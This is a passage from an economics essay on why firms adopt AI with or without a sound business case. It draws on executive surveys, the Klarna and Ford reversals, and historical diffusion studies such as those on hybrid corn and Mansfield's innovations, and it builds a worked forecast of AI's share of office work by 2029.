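A is $0.2m better off adopting whether or not B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore adopt, which benefits only their customers and leaves each firm earning $0.3m less than if neither had adopted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

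More generally, let $c$ be the system's yearly cost, $b$ the yearly saving it brings its owner and $s$ the profit that moves with the customers. Both firms adopt and both lose when

$$b < c < b + s$$

The more profit is at stake, the less the system has to save before firms buy it.

A later review would probably misjudge this investment, because the accounts would show that profit fell by $0.3m after the retailer bought the system, but not that it would have fallen by $0.5m without it. Profit before the purchase is the false baseline that Kaplan warned about, though the error matters only if customers really would leave without the system.

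Many chief executives admit to this fear. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 of them in 33 countries, and 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. That question wasn't limited to AI. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", and half said that rapid investment had left them with disconnected technology. About two-thirds also said they chose uses of AI by their ROI, so many must apply that test to some projects but not others. In a separate IBM study, *Chief AI Officers solving the ai roi puzzle* (2025), 68% of the executives in charge of AI said they started projects even if they couldn't assess the impact.

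The next survey of chief executives, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), predicts that competitive pressure will make big bets "non-negotiable". It also reports that nearly 80% of executives expect significant revenue from AI by 2030, but only 24% know where it will come from. Disappointment doesn't seem to have lowered their hopes. In 2024, 49% of chief executives expected generative AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026, but only 10% now say that AI is doing so, according to Business Today (2026). Nearly three-quarters expect it to by 2030. (The 2026 question was about AI agents, so the comparison is loose.)

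IBM reports 17% higher revenue growth at companies whose chief executives agreed with five statements, including one that puts long-term differentiation ahead of short-term ROI and another about having a team to assess quantum computing. This is weak evidence for ignoring ROI, because a fast-growing company can do so more easily. IBM also sells AI and consulting, so it benefits when executives worry about adopting AI too late.

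### Investors and boards

Listed companies also have to explain their AI plans to shareholders. To measure how investors react to an announcement, researchers compare the share's return that day with the return they would expect given the market's movement. If shares in a $1bn company rise by 2% when they would normally have risen by 0.5%, the announcement has added about $15m to the company's value. A chief executive who expected such a reaction would have a reason to announce a $1m AI system whatever its NPV.

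There is little evidence that investors reliably react this way. The rise in share prices that Gandhi and colleagues found followed the release of ChatGPT, not an announcement by the firms. *A survey of 1,000 hiring managers*, a post on the forum Tildes, states that Goldman Sachs found that by late 2025 investors were punishing companies for layoffs they attributed to AI. This account is second-hand, and investors may have been reacting to weak sales that the layoffs revealed.

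Managers seem to believe that investors and others prefer to hear about AI. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, describes a hiring survey in which 59% of managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial constraints. According to a forum post about the survey, only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, reports that announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts rise together at American public companies. That could mean that AI replaces staff, that the cuts pay for the AI, or that some companies talk about AI more than others do.

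Boards add to the pressure. Alok Ajmera, who runs the finance software company Prophix, told Noto (2026), in *CFOs Slash Hiring to Fund AI*, that chief executives and boards were pressing their teams to show productivity gains from generative AI. According to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), KPMG's chief executive, Tim Walsh, said most companies couldn't yet see a return. But the American chief executives KPMG surveyed were optimistic about the next five to ten years. A board that looks that far ahead may fund a project that would fail a two-year payback rule.

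Pressure from investors probably affects what firms say about AI more than what they do with it. A company may blame AI for a layoff without having deployed any. Greenberg's *Not Adopting AI?* reports a survey in which 75% of senior executives called their company's AI strategy "more for show" than real guidance. The survey came from WRITER, which sells AI agents and has a commercial interest in companies taking them more seriously.

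### Employees who don't ask

Employees can skip the approval process because a chatbot costs little or nothing and needs no installation. A survey of technology chiefs by the recruiter Nash Squared, described by ITPro, concluded that much of the deployment of generative AI had happened in the "shadows", as with cloud computing a decade earlier. Similarly, the MIT report on AI pilots and the Census survey both found workers using AI at firms that hadn't adopted it themselves.

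An employee's costs and gains differ from the firm's. Suppose someone at the retailer pays $20 a month for a chatbot and saves two hours a week. At $40 an hour, that time is worth about $350 a month to the retailer if the employee fills it with useful work, and nothing if the employee takes longer breaks, though the employee gains either way. Nobody writes a business case because the retailer spends nothing, but the retailer bears the risk that the employee will paste customers' records into a service it has no contract with.

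Employees can draft replies with a personal chatbot but can't connect it to the order database, so the retailer's $1.0m system still needs approval. However, unofficial use can help justify an official purchase. If 80 of the 200 customer-service staff already use their own chatbots, their manager can argue, without relying on ROI, that $72,000 of licences would bring this use under control.

### Cutting staff before the gains arrive

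A manager can also pay for AI by leaving a job vacant. The retailer's licences for 200 staff cost $72,000 a year, the same as one employee on that salary, so a department can buy them without a larger budget if it doesn't replace one such employee who leaves. Noto cites a Gartner survey of more than 300 finance executives in which companies were putting more money into AI while fewer CFOs planned to add staff.

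Some firms even cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later. A saving on pay would normally be evidence that a project had succeeded, but these firms make the saving first and then need AI to make up for the missing people. The lower wage bill shows up in the accounts at once, while slower service and lost customers take longer to appear.

The most widely reported evidence is the Return on AI Institute's survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that almost 60% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of gains, while only 2% had made large job cuts tied to AI they had actually implemented. But HRTech Cube's *Study*, which reprints the press release, puts the share that had reduced or frozen hiring at nearly 90%.

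Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* gives a breakdown that seems to explain the difference between the 60% and 90% figures. Over 600 of the executives said their businesses had laid people off in anticipation of AI, and another 29% said they had slowed hiring. So the 60% probably refers to job cuts, and the 90% to job cuts and slower hiring combined. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* also gives 60% for job cuts. It quotes the Institute's claim that cuts in anticipation of AI are thirty times as common as cuts from actual implementation. That ratio is misleading because the 2% counts only large cuts, while the 60% apparently includes small and planned ones.

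Scaled Agile, which promotes its own model for organising work around AI, sponsors the Institute, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet*. The Institute's advice to train staff and measure results fits what Scaled Agile recommends, so it deserves more suspicion than the figures on job cuts.

Even so, 60% can't be typical of firms. In an EY survey of American employers, 17% were reducing headcount because of AI (HCAMag, *Just 17% of employers reducing headcount amid AI gains*). In KPMG's survey of chief executives at large companies, 9% planned such cuts in 2026 and 55% expected to hire more. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than 90% of executives had seen no effect of AI on employment. American companies cited AI for 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or under 5% (Fortune, 2026).

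The ninefold rise in Fortune's *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (2026) seems to come from comparing those 55,000 announced cuts with the roughly 500,000 fewer jobs implied by the forecasts of the finance chiefs in Baslandze and colleagues' study. The forecast would also cover jobs that firms never fill, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

### Herding or learning?

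One explanation is herding, in which firms copy each other instead of relying on their own evidence. Suppose a technology doesn't pay, and each firm runs a trial that gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. There is a 9% chance that the first two firms both get misleadingly good results and adopt it. A third firm whose trial went badly may sensibly follow them, because two good results outweigh one bad one. Later firms will reason the same way, so a hundred firms may adopt the technology on the evidence of only two trials. Executives also have a career incentive to follow competitors, since a failure that every competitor shares is easier to excuse.

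Alternatively, firms may be trying AI on real work because that is the only way they can learn whether it helps. The median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey spent little on AI in 2025, so trying it was cheap.

A firm that deploys AI to learn will check the results, so firms that skip this step can't claim to be learning much. In the Return on AI Institute's survey, 18% of organisations that put AI into production without assessing it reported a "great deal" of value, compared with 44% of those that measured results afterwards and 85% of those that also reported them formally. These figures don't show that measurement creates value, because executives are happier to report good results than bad ones.

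How easily a firm can undo its decision also matters. Suppose the retailer expects AI to do one employee's work and could test this in a six-month trial. Acting now instead of after the trial saves $36,000 in pay if the AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the retailer still saves that pay but loses $40,000 in sales. If the retailer laid someone off, it also pays $18,000 in severance and $30,000 to recruit and train a replacement.

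| | Gain from acting early if the AI works | Loss if it doesn't | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a vacant job unfilled | $36,000 | $4,000 | 10% |
| Lay off an employee | $36,000 | $52,000 | 59% |

A firm can therefore reasonably freeze hiring while it is still unsure about AI, but it needs to be confident before it lays people off. Layoffs also remove the people whose work the firm could have compared with the AI's. Learning is a good explanation for subscriptions, pilots and some hiring freezes, but a poor one for large job cuts made before the AI is implemented. Herding may explain some of those cuts. Others probably had little to do with AI, since companies announcing AI layoffs rarely had a mature system ready to do the work, according to a Forrester report cited by Tom's Hardware.

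### Klarna, Ford and the return of human staff

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known example of a reversal. It stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023, while cutting costs ahead of going public, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Its chatbot soon handled two-thirds of customer-service requests, which Klarna said was the work of 700 full-time agents, and the company expected it to add $40m to profit in 2024.

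In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had fallen as a result (PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). Klarna had counted the savings on staff but seems to have given too little weight to the quality of its answers.

Klarna didn't give up on AI in customer service, however, as Siemiatkowski soon clarified (March (2025), *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*). He hoped the new recruits, who worked remotely, would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents rather than the chatbot. By February 2026 Klarna was crediting the chatbot with the work of 800 agents and still shrinking its workforce by not replacing people who left (Fortune (2026)). About 20% of its staff leave each year, which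 is enough to halve a workforce in roughly three years without layoffs.

Klarna reported that revenue had grown by 104% since late 2022 while operating expenses fell by 8% and headcount by 49%. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, and a count of Klarna's own employees presumably leaves out the outsourced agents.

Ford had a similar experience with quality control. In June 2026 it said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools fell short, according to an Associated Press article carried by KSL (2026). A Ford vice president said the company had "mistakenly" expected AI and its design requirements to be enough for a high-quality product (Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*). Ford kept the AI tools and credits its quality gains to combining them with its engineers' expertise.

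Nobody knows how common such reversals are. In research by the outplacement company Careerminds, cited by HCAMag, nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25–50% of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that in some studies roughly a third of companies rehired some staff or regretted the cuts. These percentages apply only to firms that had replaced people with AI. If 17% of firms cut jobs because of AI, as in the EY survey, and a third of those rehired, about 6% of all firms would have reversed cuts.

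*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites Forrester as saying that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* gives the same percentage from an April 2025 survey of 1,000 business leaders. If Forrester relied on that survey, the regret concerns AI much older than today's.

Forrester also expects employers to reverse half of these layoffs quietly, by hiring offshore or at lower pay. This would make the return on AI look better than it is. If the retailer lays off ten people earning $72,000 each and later replaces them all at $60,000, it saves $120,000 a year even if the AI does nothing. In a Gartner survey of 350 large companies, 80% had reduced their workforce, but the reductions did not correlate with higher ROI (Angelo, 2026).

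Klarna and Ford both overestimated how many people they could do without. Because they deployed AI before the returns were clear, they lost some quality and had to hire again, but both kept using the AI. These are only two large companies, though, and a firm that quietly dropped its AI system would have had little reason to announce it.

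## How should forecasts of AI diffusion account for firms' financial decisions?

Forecasts of AI diffusion should include profitability, even though some firms buy AI without a convincing business case. At the industry level, profitability has been a good guide to how fast a technology spreads. The classic evidence comes from American farms, mines, steelworks, breweries and railways.

### What hybrid corn showed

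Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing different plant lines. It yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary corn, and from the early 1930s it spread across the United States at very different speeds. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, summarised each area's experience in three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it went and where it stopped. The curve that links them is the logistic:

$$s(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-b(t-t_0)}}$$

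Here $s$ is the share of users at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $b$ is the speed and $t_0$ is the date at which the share reaches half the ceiling. If everyone eventually adopts ($K = 1$), $\ln\big(s/(1-s)\big)$ rises by $b$ each year. It equals −2.197 when the share is 10% and +2.197 when it is 90%, so moving from 10% to 90% takes $4.39/b$ years. The move takes 11 years at a speed of 0.4 and 5.5 years at 0.8.

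Farmers switched to hybrid corn fastest where it was most profitable. A 17% gain in yield is worth 8.5 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only 3.4 on an acre that yields 20. Adoption was fastest in and around Iowa, which had some of the highest yields, and slowest in parts of the South. Profit also helped determine how much land farmers eventually planted with hybrids. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only about 30–60% in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where they weren't profitable on the worst land.

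Hybrid corn spread slowly on the western edge of the Corn Belt, where corn grew poorly even though farmers weren't poor. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) uses this case to answer the objection that poverty might explain the slow uptake on poor corn land, since farmers on such land were usually poor.

Some farmers seemed slow to adopt hybrid corn only because suitable seed wasn't available yet. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area, and seed companies entered the largest markets first, so good hybrids didn't reach the South until the mid-1940s. A forecaster could similarly conclude that a small industry is slow to adopt AI when no supplier has yet built a product that suits it. Farmers also tried hybrids cautiously, and almost none planted them on all their corn land the first time.

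### Twelve industrial innovations

Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study extended Griliches's work on farms to industry, following 12 innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. Nearly all were heavy equipment that cut costs. According to Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2018), the innovations took between 0.9 and 15 years to reach half of the firms, with an average of 7.8 years.

Two measures explained most of the variation in adoption speed within each industry. One was the payback period that firms required of investments, divided by the innovation's actual payback period. The other was the outlay as a percentage of a typical firm's assets. Adoption was faster when the payback ratio was higher and slower when the outlay was larger. The table uses the equation in Mansfield (1965), *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, but omits the effect of the outlay.

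| Industry | Years from 10% to 90% of firms, payback ratio of 1.5 | Years from 10% to 90% of firms, payback ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brewing | 9 | 6 |
| Iron and steel | 16 | 8 |
| Coal | 19 | 9 |
| Railways | 21 | 9 |

Suppose steelmakers require a new machine to pay back its cost within 36 months, and it does so in 18. The ratio of the required payback period to the actual one is 2. If the steelmakers shorten the requirement to 27 months, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the machine takes twice as long to spread. On this evidence, a fairly small change in firms' financial rules can greatly slow the spread of a technology.

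However, the evidence is weaker than the equation's almost perfect fit suggests. Mansfield compared different innovations and never observed firms changing their rules. The equation uses six estimated numbers to describe 12 innovations, which makes a close fit easy to get. The sample also included only innovations that eventually succeeded.

Part of profit's effect on diffusion may also come through information. Griliches noted that people notice a large advantage sooner than a small one, so a very profitable technology would spread faster even if nobody applied a payback rule. *Competitive Diffusion* similarly argues that railways' investment in steam can't fully explain the delay in switching to diesel locomotives, and that the cost of learning about diesels also mattered.

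The profitability of adopting a technology depends on wages as well as on the technology's price. According to the research that Stokey describes, the quality-adjusted price of tractors dropped sharply early on, but farmers didn't adopt them widely until wages rose in the 1940s. Forecasts based only on the price of AI could similarly overestimate how quickly cheap tokens will lead to adoption in work where labour is also cheap.

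Adoption continues long after a firm's first purchase. Among 30 railways in Mansfield's sample, diesels took nine years on average to go from 10% to 90% of a railway's locomotives. Six railways took three or four years, and three took at least 14. While diesels were spreading, the share of railways that owned one would have been much higher than the share of trains that diesels pulled.

### A budget freeze and a stricter payback rule look alike at first

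A firm that freezes new projects for a year resumes where it left off, so the adoption curve moves a year to the right. A lasting change in the payback period firms require alters the speed of adoption, $b$. The table starts with 10% of firms having adopted AI and compares a speed of 0.8, the same speed after a one-year freeze, and a permanent fall in speed to 0.4.

| Years from now | No change | One-year freeze | Speed halved for good |
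|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 55% | 36% | 27% |
| 5 | 86% | 73% | 45% |

After one year, the share is 10% for firms under a freeze and 14% for firms under the stricter rule. Both shares reach 20% after two years, but by year five they are 28 points apart. At year two, forecasters can distinguish the two groups by their growth over the past 12 months, which is 10 points for firms coming out of a freeze and 6 points for firms under the stricter rule.

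Annual budgets cause a milder delay. If project ideas arise evenly through the year and a firm approves them once a year, they wait six months on average. With quarterly approvals, they would wait a month and a half. At the midpoint of the adoption curve, where a speed of 0.8 adds 20 percentage points a year, saving those four and a half months would raise adoption by about 7.5 points.

All of this assumes that the speed and ceiling of adoption stay constant. Griliches later wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with a curve in which time drives adoption, and had tried a version that depended directly on profitability. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, also sees no particular reason to expect constant parameters, because suppliers keep improving a technology as it spreads. AI is an extreme case, since the price of a given level of performance falls several-fold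 a year. If that keeps raising the payback ratio, adoption will speed up more than a logistic curve fitted to the past year would predict.

### From tasks AI can do to tasks worth giving it

A safer method is to forecast the steps between a capable AI system and a changed workplace. The first step is the work AI can do, and the second is the work it can do more cheaply than staff. The best-known model of the second step covers computer vision and comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper objects that measures of "exposure" show where AI might have an effect but can't predict how quickly automation will spread.

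Tasks that computer vision could affect accounted for less than 2% of US pay outside farming, and those worth automating accounted for only 0.4%, according to a brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024). Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that AI could technically do 80% of the vision tasks, but only 23% of them, measured by pay, were worth automating once the cost of adapting AI to each business was included.

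The MIT brief gives the example of a small bakery where bakers check ingredients for spoilage. If five bakers earn $50,000 each and spend 5% of their time on this, the checks cost $12,500 a year, so a $100,000 camera system would take eight years to pay for itself, even with no upkeep. A chain with 100 such bakeries spends $1.25m a year on the same task and could recover the cost of developing the system in about a month.

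The model assumes that a firm pays to adapt the AI to its own task. That was sensible for the computer vision of the time, but a bakery can now send photographs to a general-purpose AI model and pay by the token. It still has to install a camera, decide who throws out bad flour and check that the system works. Development costs have therefore fallen far more than integration costs.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, updates the model in two ways. The updated model allows one supplier to spread the development cost across many firms, which sharply increases the amount of work worth automating. It also allows a firm to automate part of a task. The last few points of accuracy are by far the most expensive, so firms often do best to automate only part of a task. Suppose staff who check invoices cost $150,000 a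 year. An AI system that handles 80% of the work for $20,000 a year would save the firm $100,000 a year, while one that handles 98% for $200,000 would lose it $53,000.

Li and colleagues estimate that when each firm pays for its own system, about 11% of vision work, measured by pay, is worth automating. Their model counts the value of partial automation and measures the accuracy each task requires in a new way, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the economics have worsened since the earlier estimate of 23%. Both estimates cover only vision. A forecaster can conclude from them that cost rules out much of what AI could technically do, and that even a successful project may leave people doing some of the work.

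### A worked forecast

Suppose someone wants to forecast what share of office work, measured by pay, AI will do at American firms by the end of 2029. Each row of the table is a share of the row above, and all the inputs are illustrative judgements.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work that AI can do well enough | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Work that AI does more cheaply than staff, counting tokens and checks | 60% | 75% | 90% |
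| Work in projects that clear the firm's threshold after integration costs | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Work in projects that firms have installed by the end of 2029 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work in those projects that staff actually hand over | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Office work that AI does | 0.4% | 4.5% | 21% |

The row for installed projects comes from the logistic curve. If firms have already installed 10% of the projects that clear their thresholds, speeds of 0.27, 0.6 and 0.87 raise that share to 20%, 40% and 60% after three years. At those speeds, going from 10% to 90% would take about 16, 7 and 5 years respectively, within the range of Mansfield's innovations.

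The high result is almost 50 times the low one, even though no single input varies by more than a factor of three. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the range narrows to roughly 1.5–9%, because someone who is too pessimistic about one input will often be too optimistic about another. But a much better AI model would probably raise several inputs at once, so the errors aren't fully independent, and a realistic range lies somewhere between the narrow range and the full one.

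A one-year freeze on new projects would leave only two years of growth, reduce the installed share to 27% and lower the central forecast to 3.0%. Firms would make up the loss a year later. If firms instead accepted payback in three years rather than two, the share of projects that clear the threshold would rise, say to 60%. The typical payback ratio would rise too, which might raise the speed to 0.7. The forecast would then be 6.4%. The change can be included in both rows without double counting because Griliches found that profitability affected both the ceiling and the speed.

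Even if firms approved every project that saved money, the central forecast would only double, to 9%, unless they also installed projects faster. In this example, financial thresholds matter a lot, but so do installation time and how much work staff give the AI.

Subscriptions need a separate calculation because firms rarely apply a payback test to them. If 90% of office staff had a chatbot in 2029 and each gave it 3% of their work, chatbots would add 2.7 percentage points, minus any overlap with the projects in the table. Forecasters would predict too few chatbot users if they applied the integration steps to subscriptions, and far too much change from integration if they assumed it would spread at the chatbot's adoption rate.

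### Can firms predict their own use?

Forecasters could ask firms what they plan to do. Highfill and Samuels' *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, the July 2026 working paper described earlier, checked firms' six-month forecasts. On average, the forecasts came within 2 percentage points of actual AI use, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though they were much less accurate in some industries than in others.

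That record is less impressive than it sounds. Under the survey's old wording, use rose by only about 1.5 points every six months, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about that much. The latest comparison is better evidence that firms can predict their AI use, because a forecast of no change from late 2025 would have missed by about four points, while the firms' own forecast missed by about one.

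Firms' forecasts of their own AI use were first too optimistic, then too cautious, then about right. Highfill and Samuels interpret this as learning, but a pattern over three years could also be luck. The remaining errors are systematic. In late 2025, businesses in finance and in professional and technical services still underestimated how much their use would grow, according to TechInformed. Much of the work in these industries happens on computers, so forecasts of their AI adoption probably need raising.

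Firms' reasons for adopting AI predicted results less well. The same paper compared the motives that early adopters gave for 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where more adopters had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. But labour's contribution to output growth showed no clear decline in industries where more had wanted to automate labour. Industry-level data make this an imprecise test, because early adopters were a small part of each industry. Even so, forecasters shouldn't convert firms' stated plans to automate directly into predicted job losses.

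### Where outside forecasters went wrong

Outside forecasters have mostly been too cautious, at least about the technology. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Forecasts of adoption missed by less. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue to reach $90bn by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100bn by July. Todd's forecast of $225bn may be too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

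The sizes of these errors aren't strictly comparable, because test scores and task shares are measured on different scales. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the stepwise forecast. Forecasters badly underestimated the first step, but much of that error didn't carry through to their forecasts for the economy because the later steps moved more slowly.

How accurate forecasts appear also depends on which ones are scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 points too low.

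*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated how fast AI would advance and underestimated how much revenue it would bring in. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Yet the scenario put the leading AI company's revenue at $38bn a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65bn, according to Todd. Spending on AI therefore doesn't follow capability in a fixed ratio, and forecasters have to predict the two separately.

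*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

### Slow firms or missing capabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They think the pace is limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, however quickly laboratories improve the models. They noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The histories of electric motors, ERP and diesel locomotives support their argument, since firms took years to reorganise around technology that already worked.

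The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that if AI could do what a human employee does, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people. It could read a company's files in minutes, and the firm could avoid the risk of a bad hire by copying an AI that had already done the job well. He attributed slow adoption mostly to abilities the models still lack, such as learning on the job.

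Coding agents support Patel's claim that a technology spreads quickly once it is good enough. Uber used up its yearly AI budget within months once the agents were good enough, without first reorganising the company. But programmers were an easy case, because their work is already text on a computer and they can often test the result themselves. The football makers of Sialkot are a counterexample to the general claim. Their new cutting method worked but spread slowly, as can happen when the people who have to use a technology lose by it.

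In the worked forecast, Patel's argument concerns the first row, and Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns the last three. Each may be right about different kinds of work. The dispute matters most for what happens after a breakthrough. If missing capabilities are the obstacle, an AI that could learn a job as a new employee does would need little integration, and every row would jump towards its high value, whereas only the first two would if organisations are the obstacle. One way to tell is to look at firms that change only the model. If their staff hand over much more work within weeks, capability was the constraint.

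Third, agents might remove the delay by doing the integration work themselves. The retailer's $1.0m customer-service system gains $0.7m in its first two years, so it would meet a two-year payback rule if the outlay fell by 30%, or $0.3m. If connecting the order and billing records costs $0.4m, agents that did three-quarters of that work for almost nothing would save about that much. They would save much less on retraining staff, and managers would still have to decide who is responsible for the system's mistakes. This outcome is most plausible at firms with orderly records and least plausible where employees know the rules but nobody has written them down.

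It would be a mistake to apply the adoption lag at an average retailer to AI research, because AI developers can use AI in their own work without waiting for the typical firm to adopt it. Their staff know the models well, get them before anyone else and don't have to persuade an outside finance director. Even a small speedup in their research may be worth more to them than any saving on office costs.

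The two are still connected, because better models raise the first row for everyone and customers' spending helps pay for the next models. But most of that spending comes from a small group of heavy users, so ordinary firms could adopt AI slowly for years without reducing developers' revenue much.

### Which news should change the forecast?

The table shows how some developments would each change the central forecast of 4.5%. The arithmetic is exact, but the size of each change in the inputs is a judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably choose changes half or twice as large.

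| Development | Change in the inputs | New forecast for 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| A new model can do more office work | Work AI can do: 60% to 65% | 4.9% |
| Token prices halve and nothing else changes | Work AI does more cheaply: 75% to 80% | 4.8% |
| The speed of adoption in the Census survey rises from about 0.5 to 0.8 for a year | Speed of installation: 0.6 to 0.7 | 5.4% |
| Finance chiefs' answers for 2026 imply a productivity gain of 1.8%, up from 0.6% | Projects that clear the threshold: 50% to 60% | 5.4% |
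| The share of workers who use AI daily doubles from 12% | Work handed over: 50% to 60% | 5.4% |
| Firms accept payback in three years instead of two | Projects that clear: 50% to 60%; speed: 0.6 to 0.7 | 6.4% |
| Agents cut the outlay on integration by 30% | Projects that clear: 50% to 65%; speed: 0.6 to 0.7 | 7.0% |
| Firms freeze new AI projects for a year | One year of installation lost | 3.0% |

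Token prices have a small effect on forecasts of AI diffusion because tokens are usually a minor part of an integration project's cost. They would matter more in a forecast of AI suppliers' revenue or of agents that use tokens heavily. A forecaster would learn more about ordinary firms from consultants' quotes for the same integration job, a year apart, than from another fall in list prices, but nobody seems to publish those quotes.

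When the Census share rises faster, the forecast should rise by only part of that increase, because the survey counts a firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that uses it every day. Workers' own reports may be more informative. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found that output had grown more since 2020 in the states and industries where more workers reported using AI. They found no such pattern with the Census measure, which they had only by industry. This is a correlation, and the more detailed worker data may explain some of the difference, but it is a reason to give workers' daily use more weight than the number of firms that have tried AI.

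Forecasters should adjust for disappointing news as much as for good news. If the finance chiefs' answers for 2026 still imply a gain of only 0.6%, a forecaster could reasonably assume that only 40% of projects clear the threshold, which would lower the forecast to 3.6%.
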